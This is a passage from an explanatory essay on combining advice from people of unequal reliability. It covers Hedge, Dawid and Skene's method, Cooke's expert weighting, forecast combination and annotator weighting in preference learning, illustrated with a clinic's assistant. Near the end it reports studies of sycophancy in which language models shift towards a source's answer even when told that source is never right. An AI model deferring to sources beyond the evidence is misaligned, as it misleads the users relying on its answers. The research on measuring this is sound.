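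Hedge is also designed only to match the best single person. Log-odds weights can do better, as they did in Shapley and Grofman's group of two experts and three less accurate people. A long record also makes Hedge slow to adjust its weights. Suppose that after these 100 questions a temporary pharmacist takes over the account and is right only half the time. The account has made 30 fewer mistakes than each colleague, and that gap now shrinks by one every ten questions, so the colleagues need about 300 more questions to catch up.

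### When nobody sees the right answer

Counting and Hedge both require someone to find out who was right. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method that doesn't. They wanted to recover patients' true responses from several recorded versions, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, and they used only the pattern of agreement between the records. The method has four steps:

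1. Guess the right answer to every question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and estimate each person's error rates, meaning how often they say "safe" about an unsafe pair and "unsafe" about a safe one.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas. In step 3, the probability that the true answer is *k* is proportional to the overall frequency of *k*, π*ₖ*, multiplied by each person's probability of giving the answer they gave if *k* is true. In step 2, a person's rate of saying *j* when the truth is *k* equals the total probability of *k* over the questions where they said *j*, divided by the total probability of *k* over all questions.

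Imagine that the clinic's staff have answered a very large number of questions and nobody has checked any of them. The pharmacist sides with the majority 82% of the time and each colleague does so 76% of the time, so the first estimates greatly understate the difference between them. When the pharmacist disagrees with both colleagues, the first recalculation gives the pharmacist only a 31% chance of being right. The gap in estimated reliability widens with each round, though, and by the sixth the lone pharmacist is more likely to be right than wrong. After many more rounds the estimates settle at 90% and 60%. (This assumes that both answers are equally common and that people make both kinds of error equally often.)

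Agreement alone can show who is reliable if people's errors are independent. On the scale *s* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is a person's reliability, guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Two people then agree with probability (1 + *s*₁*s*₂)/2. The pharmacist agrees with each colleague 58% of the time, so *s*₁*s*₂ is 0.16 for each of those pairs. The colleagues agree with each other 52% of the time, so their product is 0.04. The pharmacist's *s*² is therefore 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, which gives an *s* of 0.8 and a reliability of 90%.

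Reliabilities of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that people are right more often than not. *SkillAggregation* (2024) makes this assumption by starting every accuracy between 50% and 100%. The method also needs a lot of data when some people are barely better than chance. The colleagues' 52% agreement rate is only two points above chance, and over 100 questions luck alone typically moves an agreement rate by about five points.

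Above all, people's errors must be independent given the true answer. If the director and receptionist both copy the same website, they always agree. The arithmetic then gives a reliability of 100% for each of them and 58% for the pharmacist, even though the website is right only 60% of the time.

Shared errors also cause problems in real data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the method on panels of language models that judge text. On one dataset it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, while on another it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten such judges carried as much information as about 3.5 independent ones, and recommends using a small set of trusted answers to choose between voting methods. A clinic that learns weights from agreement should check at least some of the answers.

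Dawid and Skene's method needs a lot of data even when the judges' errors are independent. *AGORA* (2026) estimates judges' reliability with a different statistical model and finds that their method needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy.

### Cooke's method

The most thorough tests of learned weights on human experts concern a method that Roger Cooke developed for fields where data are scarce, such as nuclear safety. Before the experts answer the real question, they answer *seed questions* whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the expert sees a 5% chance of the truth being below the low value and a 5% chance of it being above the high one.

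Each expert then gets two scores. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were correct would do at least this badly by luck. About one true value in ten should fall outside the expert's range. If seven out of ten do, the probability of doing that badly by luck is about 1 in 110,000, and the expert gets almost no weight. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The group's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

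In early comparisons, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons used the same seed questions and the same scoring formula to set the weights and to test them.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran a fairer test on 33 later studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. The learned weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. The combined score of the learned weights was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set them, but only 1.4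 times on new ones.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. The learned weights won in 42 of the studies because they gave narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on new questions was 0.43, worse than the 0.54 for equal weights, so anyone who cares more about calibration than narrowness could reasonably prefer equal weights.

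The same data can be used to compare single best guesses. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' middle values, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with learned weights. It was 1.46 times as large as when they averaged the experts' full distributions equally and took the middle of the result. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that averaging the distributions equally gave an error only about 13% larger than using learned weights. Most of the improvement over averaging middle values came from asking the experts how unsure they were.

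They also tested whether some experts were better than others or just lucky. If luck explained the differences, randomly swapping answers between the members of a panel should leave the spread of scores about the same. It didn't, and the odds against luck were between a million to one and a trillion to one. So even within a group of professionals, there are differences in skill for an assistant to learn.

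But the record must contain enough independent questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines seed questions that share a cause, such as questions about the same economic indicator in several regions. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided as much information as an estimated 11 to 13 independent ones. Similarly, the clinic would learn less about its pharmacist from ten questions about one family of drugs than from ten unrelated ones.

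### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have used learned weights for longer, with more discouraging results. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a plain average of several forecasts often beats a carefully weighted one. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. It is a puzzle because equal weights are one of the options open to a weighting method, so a good method should do at least as well. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, a simple equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

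The usual explanation is estimation error. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weights are 55% and 45%, which give a combined variance of 0.545, compared with 0.550 for equal weights. Even the best weights therefore reduce the variance by less than 1%. Estimated weights beat equal weights only if they are within about 4.5 percentage points of the best ones. If the errors are normally distributed, getting that close takes around 120 past forecasts from each person. With only 20, the estimated weights give a variance of about 0.57, which is worse than equal weights.

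If the variances are instead 1 and 4, the best weights are 80% and 20%, which give a variance of 0.80, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. Weights learned from just ten past forecasts per person bring the variance down to about 0.85.

More forecasters make the problem harder, because the best weights also depend on how their errors are correlated. With ten forecasters, there are 55 variances and covariances to estimate. Ren and Wang (2025) note in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* that the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters has too few observations to do this reliably. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis showing that an estimated "optimal" weight is often further from the true optimum than an equal weight. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a simple average, or weights that ignore the correlations,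 when past data are limited.

Estimation error may not be the full explanation. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the underlying forecasts vary so much that they can hide even large differences between weighting methods. On this view, the weighted forecast may be no worse than the simple average, and the usual tests can't tell them apart. Economists have not settled the question, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still tries to clarify it.

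Small choices in method can also change whether performance-based weights beat equal ones. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared the two for predictions of Covid deaths in the United States. Performance weights helped a group of computer models and hurt a group of human forecasters when missing forecasts were filled in one way, but did the reverse when they were filled in another way.

Cooke's results can be reconciled with the puzzle, because learned weights help when people differ a lot and the record is long enough to show it. In Cooke and colleagues' data, the advantage over equal weights was larger in studies where one expert was good enough to receive all the weight. *AGORA* found the same among language models, where the gain over a plain average grew as the judges became more unequal. The clinic's pharmacist is far better than the other two on drugs, so a record should help there.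 Learning which of two equally qualified pharmacists is slightly better would probably not be worth the effort.

### What written weights are good for

The director could avoid this estimation by writing a rule such as "On drug safety, follow the pharmacist." The rule works on the first day, when there is no track record. Staff can read it and predict what the assistant will do, and a lucky or unlucky month won't change it.

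A written rule is also easier to challenge. If the receptionist thinks it gives too little weight to the person who answers the phone, they can complain to whoever wrote it and point to the sentence they object to. With a learned weight, they would first have to find out what the weight is and which past answers produced it. This matters most for questions of authority, because people may accept a decision they dislike if the right person made it under a known rule. A statistical estimate can't provide that legitimacy.

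But a written rule stays the same when the facts change. "Follow the pharmacist" applies equally to a pharmacist with 20 years' experience and to a temporary replacement. A written rule also depends on the judgment of whoever wrote it, who is usually senior. Suppose the director sincerely believes that the director and the pharmacist are each right about drugs 90% of the time, and writes those figures into the rule. Whenever the two disagree, their weights cancel and the receptionist decides. This gives the same result as a simple majority vote, and the clinic's accuracy drops from 90% to 79%.

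Qualifications predict reliability somewhat. The article on material flow analysis describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical college scored significantly better than their students on technical questions. But qualifications are a poor guide to which professionals can judge their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

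### What learned weights are good for

An assistant that learns can notice when an adviser is worse than their title suggests, or when a good adviser starts giving bad advice. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) presents a Bayesian memory for a language model that consults six others. The memory estimates each adviser's reliability on different kinds of question, starting at 50% and updating from verified answers. It also tracks the model's own reliability, so the model can decide not to consult anyone.

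Feng and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On the harder tasks, the model Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% by itself.

| Share of misleading answers | Advice without the memory | Advice with the memory | How often it consulted, with the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8 | 76.1 | 90% |
| 50% | 60.4 | 71.6 | 76% |
| 100% | 50.6 | 68.6 | 21% |

The option to ignore every adviser was important. A version that had to consult advisers on every question eventually did worse than the model working alone, because relative weights rank the advisers but don't show whether any of them is worth consulting.

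Learning also has problems. The assistant has no record for new people or new topics, and a person's reliability can change, as the temporary pharmacist showed. One way to handle such changes is to give older answers less weight. If the assistant multiplies its past counts by 0.98 before adding each new answer, the record never holds more than about 50 answers' worth of evidence, so the assistant notices a change sooner but its estimates never become very precise. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) instead has an agent keep estimating an adviser's quality as it works, and reports that the agent adapts when the quality changes.

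The clinic may also get feedback only on advice it follows. If the pharmacist says "safe", the patient takes both drugs and any reaction shows up, but if the pharmacist says "unsafe", the patient doesn't take both and nobody finds out whether they would have been fine. The cautious pharmacist described earlier is right 99% of the time when saying "safe" and 84% of the time when saying "unsafe". An assistant that got feedback only on the "safe" answers would estimate the pharmacist's reliability at 99% instead of 90%, and give the pharmacist twice the weight.

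*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 324 scenarios in which a model sees how well its partner does if it delegates a task, but learns nothing about the partner if it takes over the task or pays for a guaranteed backup. Each scenario has three decisions, and Chu and Huang calculated the best choice at every point. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3%.

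The clinic could fill the gap by looking up a random sample of drug questions in a reference work, whether or not it followed the advice. But checking takes time or money, and models don't always judge well when it is worthwhile. In one set of scenarios, the seven models Chu and Huang tested bought 108 tests that weren't worth the cost, including 61 that would have had no value even if they were free.

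Finally, people who know that their record determines their influence may try to game it.

### Fixed authority, estimated reliability

The clinic can combine the two approaches by fixing authority in writing and letting the assistant estimate reliability within written limits.

| What has to be set | Who or what sets it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who may decide a matter | The director, in a written policy | When the director rewrites the policy |
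| A person's starting reliability on a topic | The same policy, based on qualifications | It counts for less as the record grows |
| Their current reliability on the topic | The record of checked answers | After each checked answer |
| The highest and lowest reliability allowed | The policy | When the director rewrites the policy |

The Bayesian formula makes it easy to include a written judgment, which can serve as the prior. The policy could start the pharmacist at nine right answers and one wrong on every drug topic. On rare drugs, where the pharmacist is right only 58% of the time, three right answers out of five would lower the estimate from 90% to 80%, and 29 out of 50 would lower it to 63%. With a stronger prior, a run of bad luck would lower the estimate less, but a real weakness would take longer to show.

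*Online Learning* (2018) notes that Hedge can use written starting weights in the same way. If person *i* starts with a share π*ᵢ* of the weight, the regret relative to that person is at most ln(1/π*ᵢ*)/η + η*T*/8. In the example with 100 questions, starting the pharmacist at 80% lowers the bound from 7.4 to 4.5. If the receptionist started at 10% and turned out to be the best of the three, the bound would be 11.5, so a wrong guess can add a few mistakes.

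If the policy keeps every estimate between 50% and 95%, the weights stay between 0 and 2.94. Nobody becomes impossible to outvote, and the assistant never treats a colleague's word as evidence for the opposite. But someone who is right 99% of the time gets a weight of at most 2.94, instead of the 4.60 their accuracy warrants.

Staff should be able to see the record and challenge it, because with only ten answers, one dispute can change the weight considerably. If the pharmacist successfully appeals against the single mistake, the record goes from nine out of ten to ten out of ten, and the weight rises from 1.61 to 2.40 under the uniform prior. The policy also has to specify who marks the answers. If the director decides which answers count as right, the director's views on pharmacology will influence the weights again, so it would be better to check the answers against a reference work or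 the later outcome.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted Cooke's approach to a panel of seven language models and compared one weight per model with separate weights for each subject. The single weights did better with five seed questions per subject (86.5% to 85.9%), but the separate weights did better with fifty (87.4% to 86.8%). This supports starting from a person's general record and moving towards topic-by-topic estimates as answers accumulate.

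Separate weights helped more when reliability depended on the subject. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts to three real models. The artificial experts were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, a majority vote was right 71.6% of the time, single weights 84.7% and separate weights 88.9%.

Current models may also be able to judge reliability from a track record without much help. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified their most reliable peer from past interactions more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, and the leading models did so over 85% of the time on a harder set.

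There is much less evidence for the parts that involve people's rights. In the experiments by Zheng and Zhang and by Feng and colleagues, the advisers are language models with no authority. Cooke's experts are human, but they answer prepared questions for an analyst and don't give orders to a shared assistant. None of these experiments tests whether staff would accept the written limits, use the right to appeal, or trust the assistant more because of them.

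The clinic could at least test the learned part before relying on it. It could set the weights using four-fifths of its checked answers and compare them with equal weights on the rest, much as Colson and Cooke did. They suggest that equal weights may be the better choice when learned weights perform better only on the questions used to set them.

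## How can an AI learn goals from teachers of unequal competence?

The assistant can check a claim about two drugs in a reference work, but it can't look up which of two leaflets the clinic would rather give its patients. Developers usually teach a model such preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a score, called a *reward*. The people who compare the answers, called annotators or teachers, often disagree. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points to three well-known projects that treated all feedback as coming from one teacher, although their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

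Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts leaflets about medicines, and the staff compare pairs of drafts. For now, assume they all want the same kind of leaflet, but the pharmacist picks the better draft more often than the receptionist does.

### A model of fallible choice

The usual model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people pick the better option more often the larger the difference in value. If *R*(*A*) and *R*(*B*) are the rewards of two drafts, a teacher prefers *A* to *B* with probability

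1/(1 + e^(−β(*R*(*A*) − *R*(*B*)))).

The parameter β measures the teacher's reliability. (It is not the constant β in direct preference optimisation.) A teacher with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better draft.

| Difference in reward | Picks the better draft, β = 1 | Picks the better draft, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
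| 2 | 88% | over 99.9% |

In this model, a person's accuracy depends on how hard the comparison is. The log-odds of picking the better draft are β times the difference in reward, so the second teacher's choice on any given pair should get five times the log-odds weight of the first's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes giving each annotator a separate β as a common way to model differences in reliability or expertise.

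### What comparisons can't reveal

If the pharmacist prefers draft *A* to draft *B* 92% of the time, β could be 5 and the difference in reward 0.5, or β could be 1 and the difference 2.5. One teacher's choices determine only the product of β and the difference. An assistant that only has to pick the best draft can ignore this, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. But it can't tell whether a better leaflet is worth ten more minutes of the pharmacist's time.

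With a second teacher who has the same values, the system can compare reliabilities. If the receptionist prefers *A* to *B* 62% of the time, the receptionist's log-odds are 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the pharmacist. The difference in reward is the same for both, so the pharmacist's β must be five times as high. Freedman and colleagues prove that this method recovers every teacher's β up to a shared scale. They tested it on two simulated teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1 and got a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to tell these two apart but too large to separate teachers of similar ability.

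A calibration exercise can fix the scale of β, which measures how rationally a person gives feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), people first give feedback on a task whose reward function the researchers have chosen, so β is the only unknown. A clinic could similarly ask staff to compare leaflets using a marking scheme, although someone who applies the scheme well may still judge leaflets poorly without one.

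If β can be negative, as it would be for a teacher who reliably picks the worse option, the data fit equally well with every reward reversed and the good and bad teachers swapped. Dawid and Skene's method has much the same ambiguity. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) deals with it by assuming that reliable teachers outnumber those who reliably choose wrongly. When this held, the paper's method found the right sign in about 99% of synthetic tests.

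### Choosing which teacher to ask

Rachel Freedman co-wrote three studies that applied the Boltzmann model to the choice of teacher. The first, *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), let β vary with the question as well as the teacher. It used comparisons from four artificial teachers, each an expert on a different part of a task, to train two simulated machines, one that balances a pole on a cart and one that walks.

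The pole-balancer's average reward rose from 396 to 756, and the walker's from 259 to 890, when the most expert teacher answered each question instead of a randomly chosen one. The walker's improvement is convincing, but the pole-balancer's scores varied so much across the five runs of each method that luck could explain some of its improvement. Daniels-Koch and Freedman told the algorithm which teacher was the expert on each question, which a real system would have to find out.

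No teacher was an expert on some questions, because the two options came from different teachers' areas. At the clinic, the pharmacist can compare two drug warnings and the receptionist can compare two appointment reminders, but neither may be good at judging whether a better warning is worth a worse reminder. Asking mainly about similar options raised the walker's score to 950 but lowered the pole-balancer's to 580, possibly because comparing similar options can be uninformative.

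*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that always asking the most reliable teacher can be wrong. A teacher who never makes a mistake reveals which of two drafts is better but not by how much. Less reliable teachers pick the worse draft more often when the two are close in quality, so how often they make mistakes helps show the size of the difference.

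Suppose the assistant already knows that draft *A* is better than draft *B* and is trying to find out whether the difference in value is 0.5 or 2. The teacher with a β of 5 picks *A* 92% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. The teacher with a β of 1 picks *A* 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, a larger gap. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, one answer from the less reliable teacher provides about 70% more information. But if the assistant doesn't yet know which draft is better, it should ask the more reliable teacher.

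Barnett and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 21 teachers, whose β values ran from 0 to 4. The learner used 100 comparisons to estimate how much cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness mattered in a restaurant. It did better when it chose the teacher whose answer should most reduce its error than when it always asked the most reliable teacher or chose at random. It began with highly reliable teachers and moved to less reliable ones as it grew surer of the preference order. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different setting, where learning people's utilities becomes impossible as their choices approach perfect rationality.

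This advantage depends on why people make mistakes. If the receptionist picks the wrong draft one time in ten because the phone rings, no matter how much the drafts differ, those mistakes don't show how much better one draft is. Barnett and colleagues' artificial teachers follow the Boltzmann model exactly, and the learner knows each one's β. Real people also have systematic biases, which the model leaves out. The clinic therefore shouldn't seek out careless judges, and could simply ask how much better one draft is.

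The third study, by Freedman and colleagues, also accounts for the time spent asking. At each step, an agent either acts on what it knows or asks a teacher. In one example, the agent recommends conferences to a student who finds application papers most relevant (8), then benchmark papers (5), then theory papers (1). One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average relevance of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The student's ranking of the three types is the same in both cases, so a teacher who only compared pairs of types, without error, could not show the agent which conference to recommend.

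The agent could ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first answers at random and the last almost never makes a mistake, so only the second can reveal how much the types of paper differ in value. That professor prefers application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if the difference in value is 3 and 50.25% if it is 1. Telling these rates apart with confidence would take tens of thousands of answers, and each run had only 1,000 steps.

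Over 20 such tasks, the agent that chose when and whom to ask earned the most reward and learned the relevance scores most accurately. An agent that chose only when to ask, and got its answers from a random professor, typically failed to find the best conference. This comparison is better evidence that choosing the teacher helps than the comparison with simpler methods, because those methods relied on the professor with a β of 0.01 and so had little to learn from.

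### Mistakes or different values?

All three studies assume that the teachers want the same thing. Suppose instead that the clinic's staff want different things. They compare 100 pairs of leaflets, with a full version and a short version in each pair. The pharmacist and the director choose the full version 80 times, while the receptionist, who sees patients throw long leaflets away, chooses it 20 times.

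A model with one shared reward can represent the receptionist's disagreement only as a difference in reliability. If β can't be negative, the receptionist's β comes out at zero and the assistant ignores their choices. Hosseini and colleagues' method, which allows negative values, would give the receptionist's choices as much weight as the others' but reverse them, so each vote for a short leaflet would count as a vote for a long one. Reversal is useful when a teacher has misread the scale or is trying to sabotage a robot, but the receptionist's preference is legitimate, and the assistant would be acting against it.

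The opposite mistake, treating an error as a preference, also does harm. If a tired colleague overlooks a dosing error in a draft leaflet and prefers that draft, an assistant that treats the choice as a matter of taste will learn to write leaflets with dosing errors for that colleague.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers should fix disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, but record disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. Comparisons alone may not be enough to tell the two kinds apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers can't identify the mix of preferences among annotators from choices between two answers. To identify it, they need people to rank at least three.

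Another approach is to ask the same person twice. A receptionist who chooses the short leaflet 80% of the time will make the same choice on both occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), as will the pharmacist. Someone who clicks at random will do so only 50% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on this consistency, including when the framing or order of the options changes, and giving inconsistent annotators less weight in training. This wouldn't penalise the receptionist for disagreeing with colleagues, but it would lower the score of someone who changes their answer because both drafts are equally good, and it would miss someone who overlooks the same dosing error every time.

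The problem also arises with real data. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people from 75 countries. They fitted one reward for everyone and predicted each person's "rationality" from characteristics such as age, religion and location. People aged 55 to 64 scored 0.283 above the baseline group, and people in the United States 0.158 above it. They interpret such differences as differences in reliability. But people whose tastes match the shared reward will also score higher, so Americans may score higher only because the reward fits their tastes better. A developer who used these scores as weights could give people of some nationalities less influence because their preferences differ.

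Raj's *PEBS* (2026) casts doubt on whether demographics can predict reliability. PRISM participants score answers from 0 to 100, and some use only a narrow part of the scale. Raj estimated each person's starting level and how much their scores rise with the model's reward, and moved both estimates towards the average when there was little data. This reduced the error in predicting people's scores by 8.58% compared with using the same conversion from reward to score for everyone. Six characteristics, including age, region and education, explained almost none of the variation between people. Only the link between gender and starting level survived a correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance. Adjusting for each person's scale can't improve the choice between two answers, because stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change which answer scores higher.

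Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of teachers' rationality could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and lead a system to consult some groups less. They recommend checking the estimates for such bias.

Sometimes several answers may be right. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. People may reasonably accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The study asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so training on only the winning answer would discard another that most of the judges accepted.

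However, the participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support. So we can't tell from the headline figure whether people accepted several answers because of distinct cultural viewpoints or because they were easy to please. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of real differences.

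Whether expertise should count depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes using annotators as evidence from treating them as an authority. If the clinic wants to know which leaflet describes a risk correctly, it should choose the best judges. If it is asking patients what they want to be told, their answers should count regardless of their expertise.

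### Weighting annotators in language model training

Huang, Zong and colleagues tested reliability weights on language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026). They started with two datasets in which several people had judged the helpfulness of the same pairs of answers. One had 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators, and the other had 11,824 pairs. They used a version of Dawid and Skene's method to estimate each annotator's reliability and whether the true preference was for the first answer, the second or neither. They then discarded the ties and trained on the rest.

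They also gave each remaining pair a weight based on how strongly the annotators agreed, with more reliable annotators counting for more. If *s* is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the weighted vote is evenly split, the weight is

½(tanh(*s*/λ) + 1),

where λ is a constant. With λ at 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split between equally reliable people gets 0.51. So even a badly disputed pair counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

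Huang and colleagues applied this to two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three training methods. They measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. These are some of the results on the larger group of annotators, in percentages:

| Model and training method | Test | Simple vote | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 35.6 | 38.3 |
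| Llama, DPO | Arena-Hard | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen, DPO | Arena-Hard | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen, IPO | Arena-Hard | 81.3 | 80.9 |

Across both datasets, the weighted version did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. In the other four, it did worse by about one percentage point or less. Most of the benefit came from estimating the preferences. For Llama with DPO, that step alone raised the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.4%, while weighting by agreement alone lowered it to 42.5%.

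The method improves results partly by discarding pairs it treats as ties. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% in the first dataset and from 12% to 32% in the second. Removing the pairs annotators said they were least confident about gave a smaller improvement, so the method does more than drop hard cases. But people may have wanted different things in some of the discarded pairs, and the model learns nothing from those pairs about how to handle the disagreement.

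It is also uncertain how well the method measured individual people's reliability. On the first dataset, the lowest reliability scores mostly went to annotators who had judged very few pairs. The second dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the list in place of an annotator's identity, which means one "annotator" could be several people. The gains show that the method can produce better training data, but they are weaker evidence that it found the more competent judges.

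The assistant could make competence easier to measure by asking narrower questions. It could ask which leaflet describes the risks more accurately and which one patients will find easier to follow, rather than which is better. Staff are more likely to share a standard on each of these questions, so differences in β would mostly reflect skill. The receptionist might be the best judge of which leaflet is easier to follow. The director could then decide how much weight to give accuracy and ease of reading.

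## Do language models give expertise the weight it deserves?

The methods described so far assign each person a weight outside the language model. If the clinic instead puts its three messages into a prompt, the model does the weighing itself and nobody sees the weights. Researchers measure them indirectly by varying who makes a claim in the prompt and checking how much the model's answer changes.

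### How far should the answer move?

The standard is the log-odds rule, under which a calibrated model adds the source's weight to its own log-odds. A reliable source therefore moves the model further than an unreliable one, and the same claim overturns an uncertain answer more easily than a confident one.

Most of the experiments use multiple-choice questions. Suppose a source picks the right option out of four with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. When it names an option, the log-odds of that option should shift by

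ln(3*r*/(1 − *r*)).

The shift is zero for a source that is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and negative for a less accurate source. For a source that is right 90% of the time, it is ln 27, or 3.30.

Suppose a model rates A most likely among four options, but a source that is right 90% of the time names B. If the model gave A a 60% chance and split the rest evenly, B's probability rises to 81% and the model should change its answer. If it gave A 97% and each other option 1%, B's probability rises only to 21% and the model should keep A.

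*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user beyond what the evidence supports. An experiment that only counts changed answers can't establish sycophancy, because a calibrated model might make some of the same changes.

### When the prompt states a source's accuracy

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, directly with this standard. For each of 200 questions per model, they told the model that a predictor with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular option. They sampled 200 answers to each version of the question to estimate how much the option's log-odds had shifted.

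| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

As the predictor's stated accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, the correct shift rises by 5.89, but Qwen's rose by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Both models moved towards the predictor's choice even when the prompt said the predictor was never right. Qwen's shift at 95% was almost perfect, so a test that used only reliable sources would have made Qwen look calibrated.

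The models responded to a plain denial. When a professor thought the answer was *not* a given option, Qwen's log-odds for that option fell by 3.1 and Gemma's by 1.5. But the models failed to infer that an option is less likely to be right when a usually wrong source recommends it.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues also replaced the stated accuracy with a description of the speaker. The formula above converts the resulting shifts back into accuracies. On average, Qwen treated "a professor" like a source that is right 94% of the time, "my dog" like one that is right 79% of the time, and "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" like one that is right 34% of the time, which is still better than guessing. Gemma's figures were 91%, 73% and 34%.

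The models did follow the standard in one respect. The average shift for a given source was about the same whether the model initially gave the option a 10% or a 90% chance, as it should be if the model adds a fixed weight to its log-odds.

A clinic would probably use a much larger model than these. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on exam questions they answered correctly on their own. A source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90% then backed a wrong answer, and the models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. So larger models do respond to stated reliability, but the paper didn't calculate how strong the response should have been. Questions in this exam set usually have ten options, so even a source that is right 20% of the time beats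 guessing.

### Titles and "verified sources"

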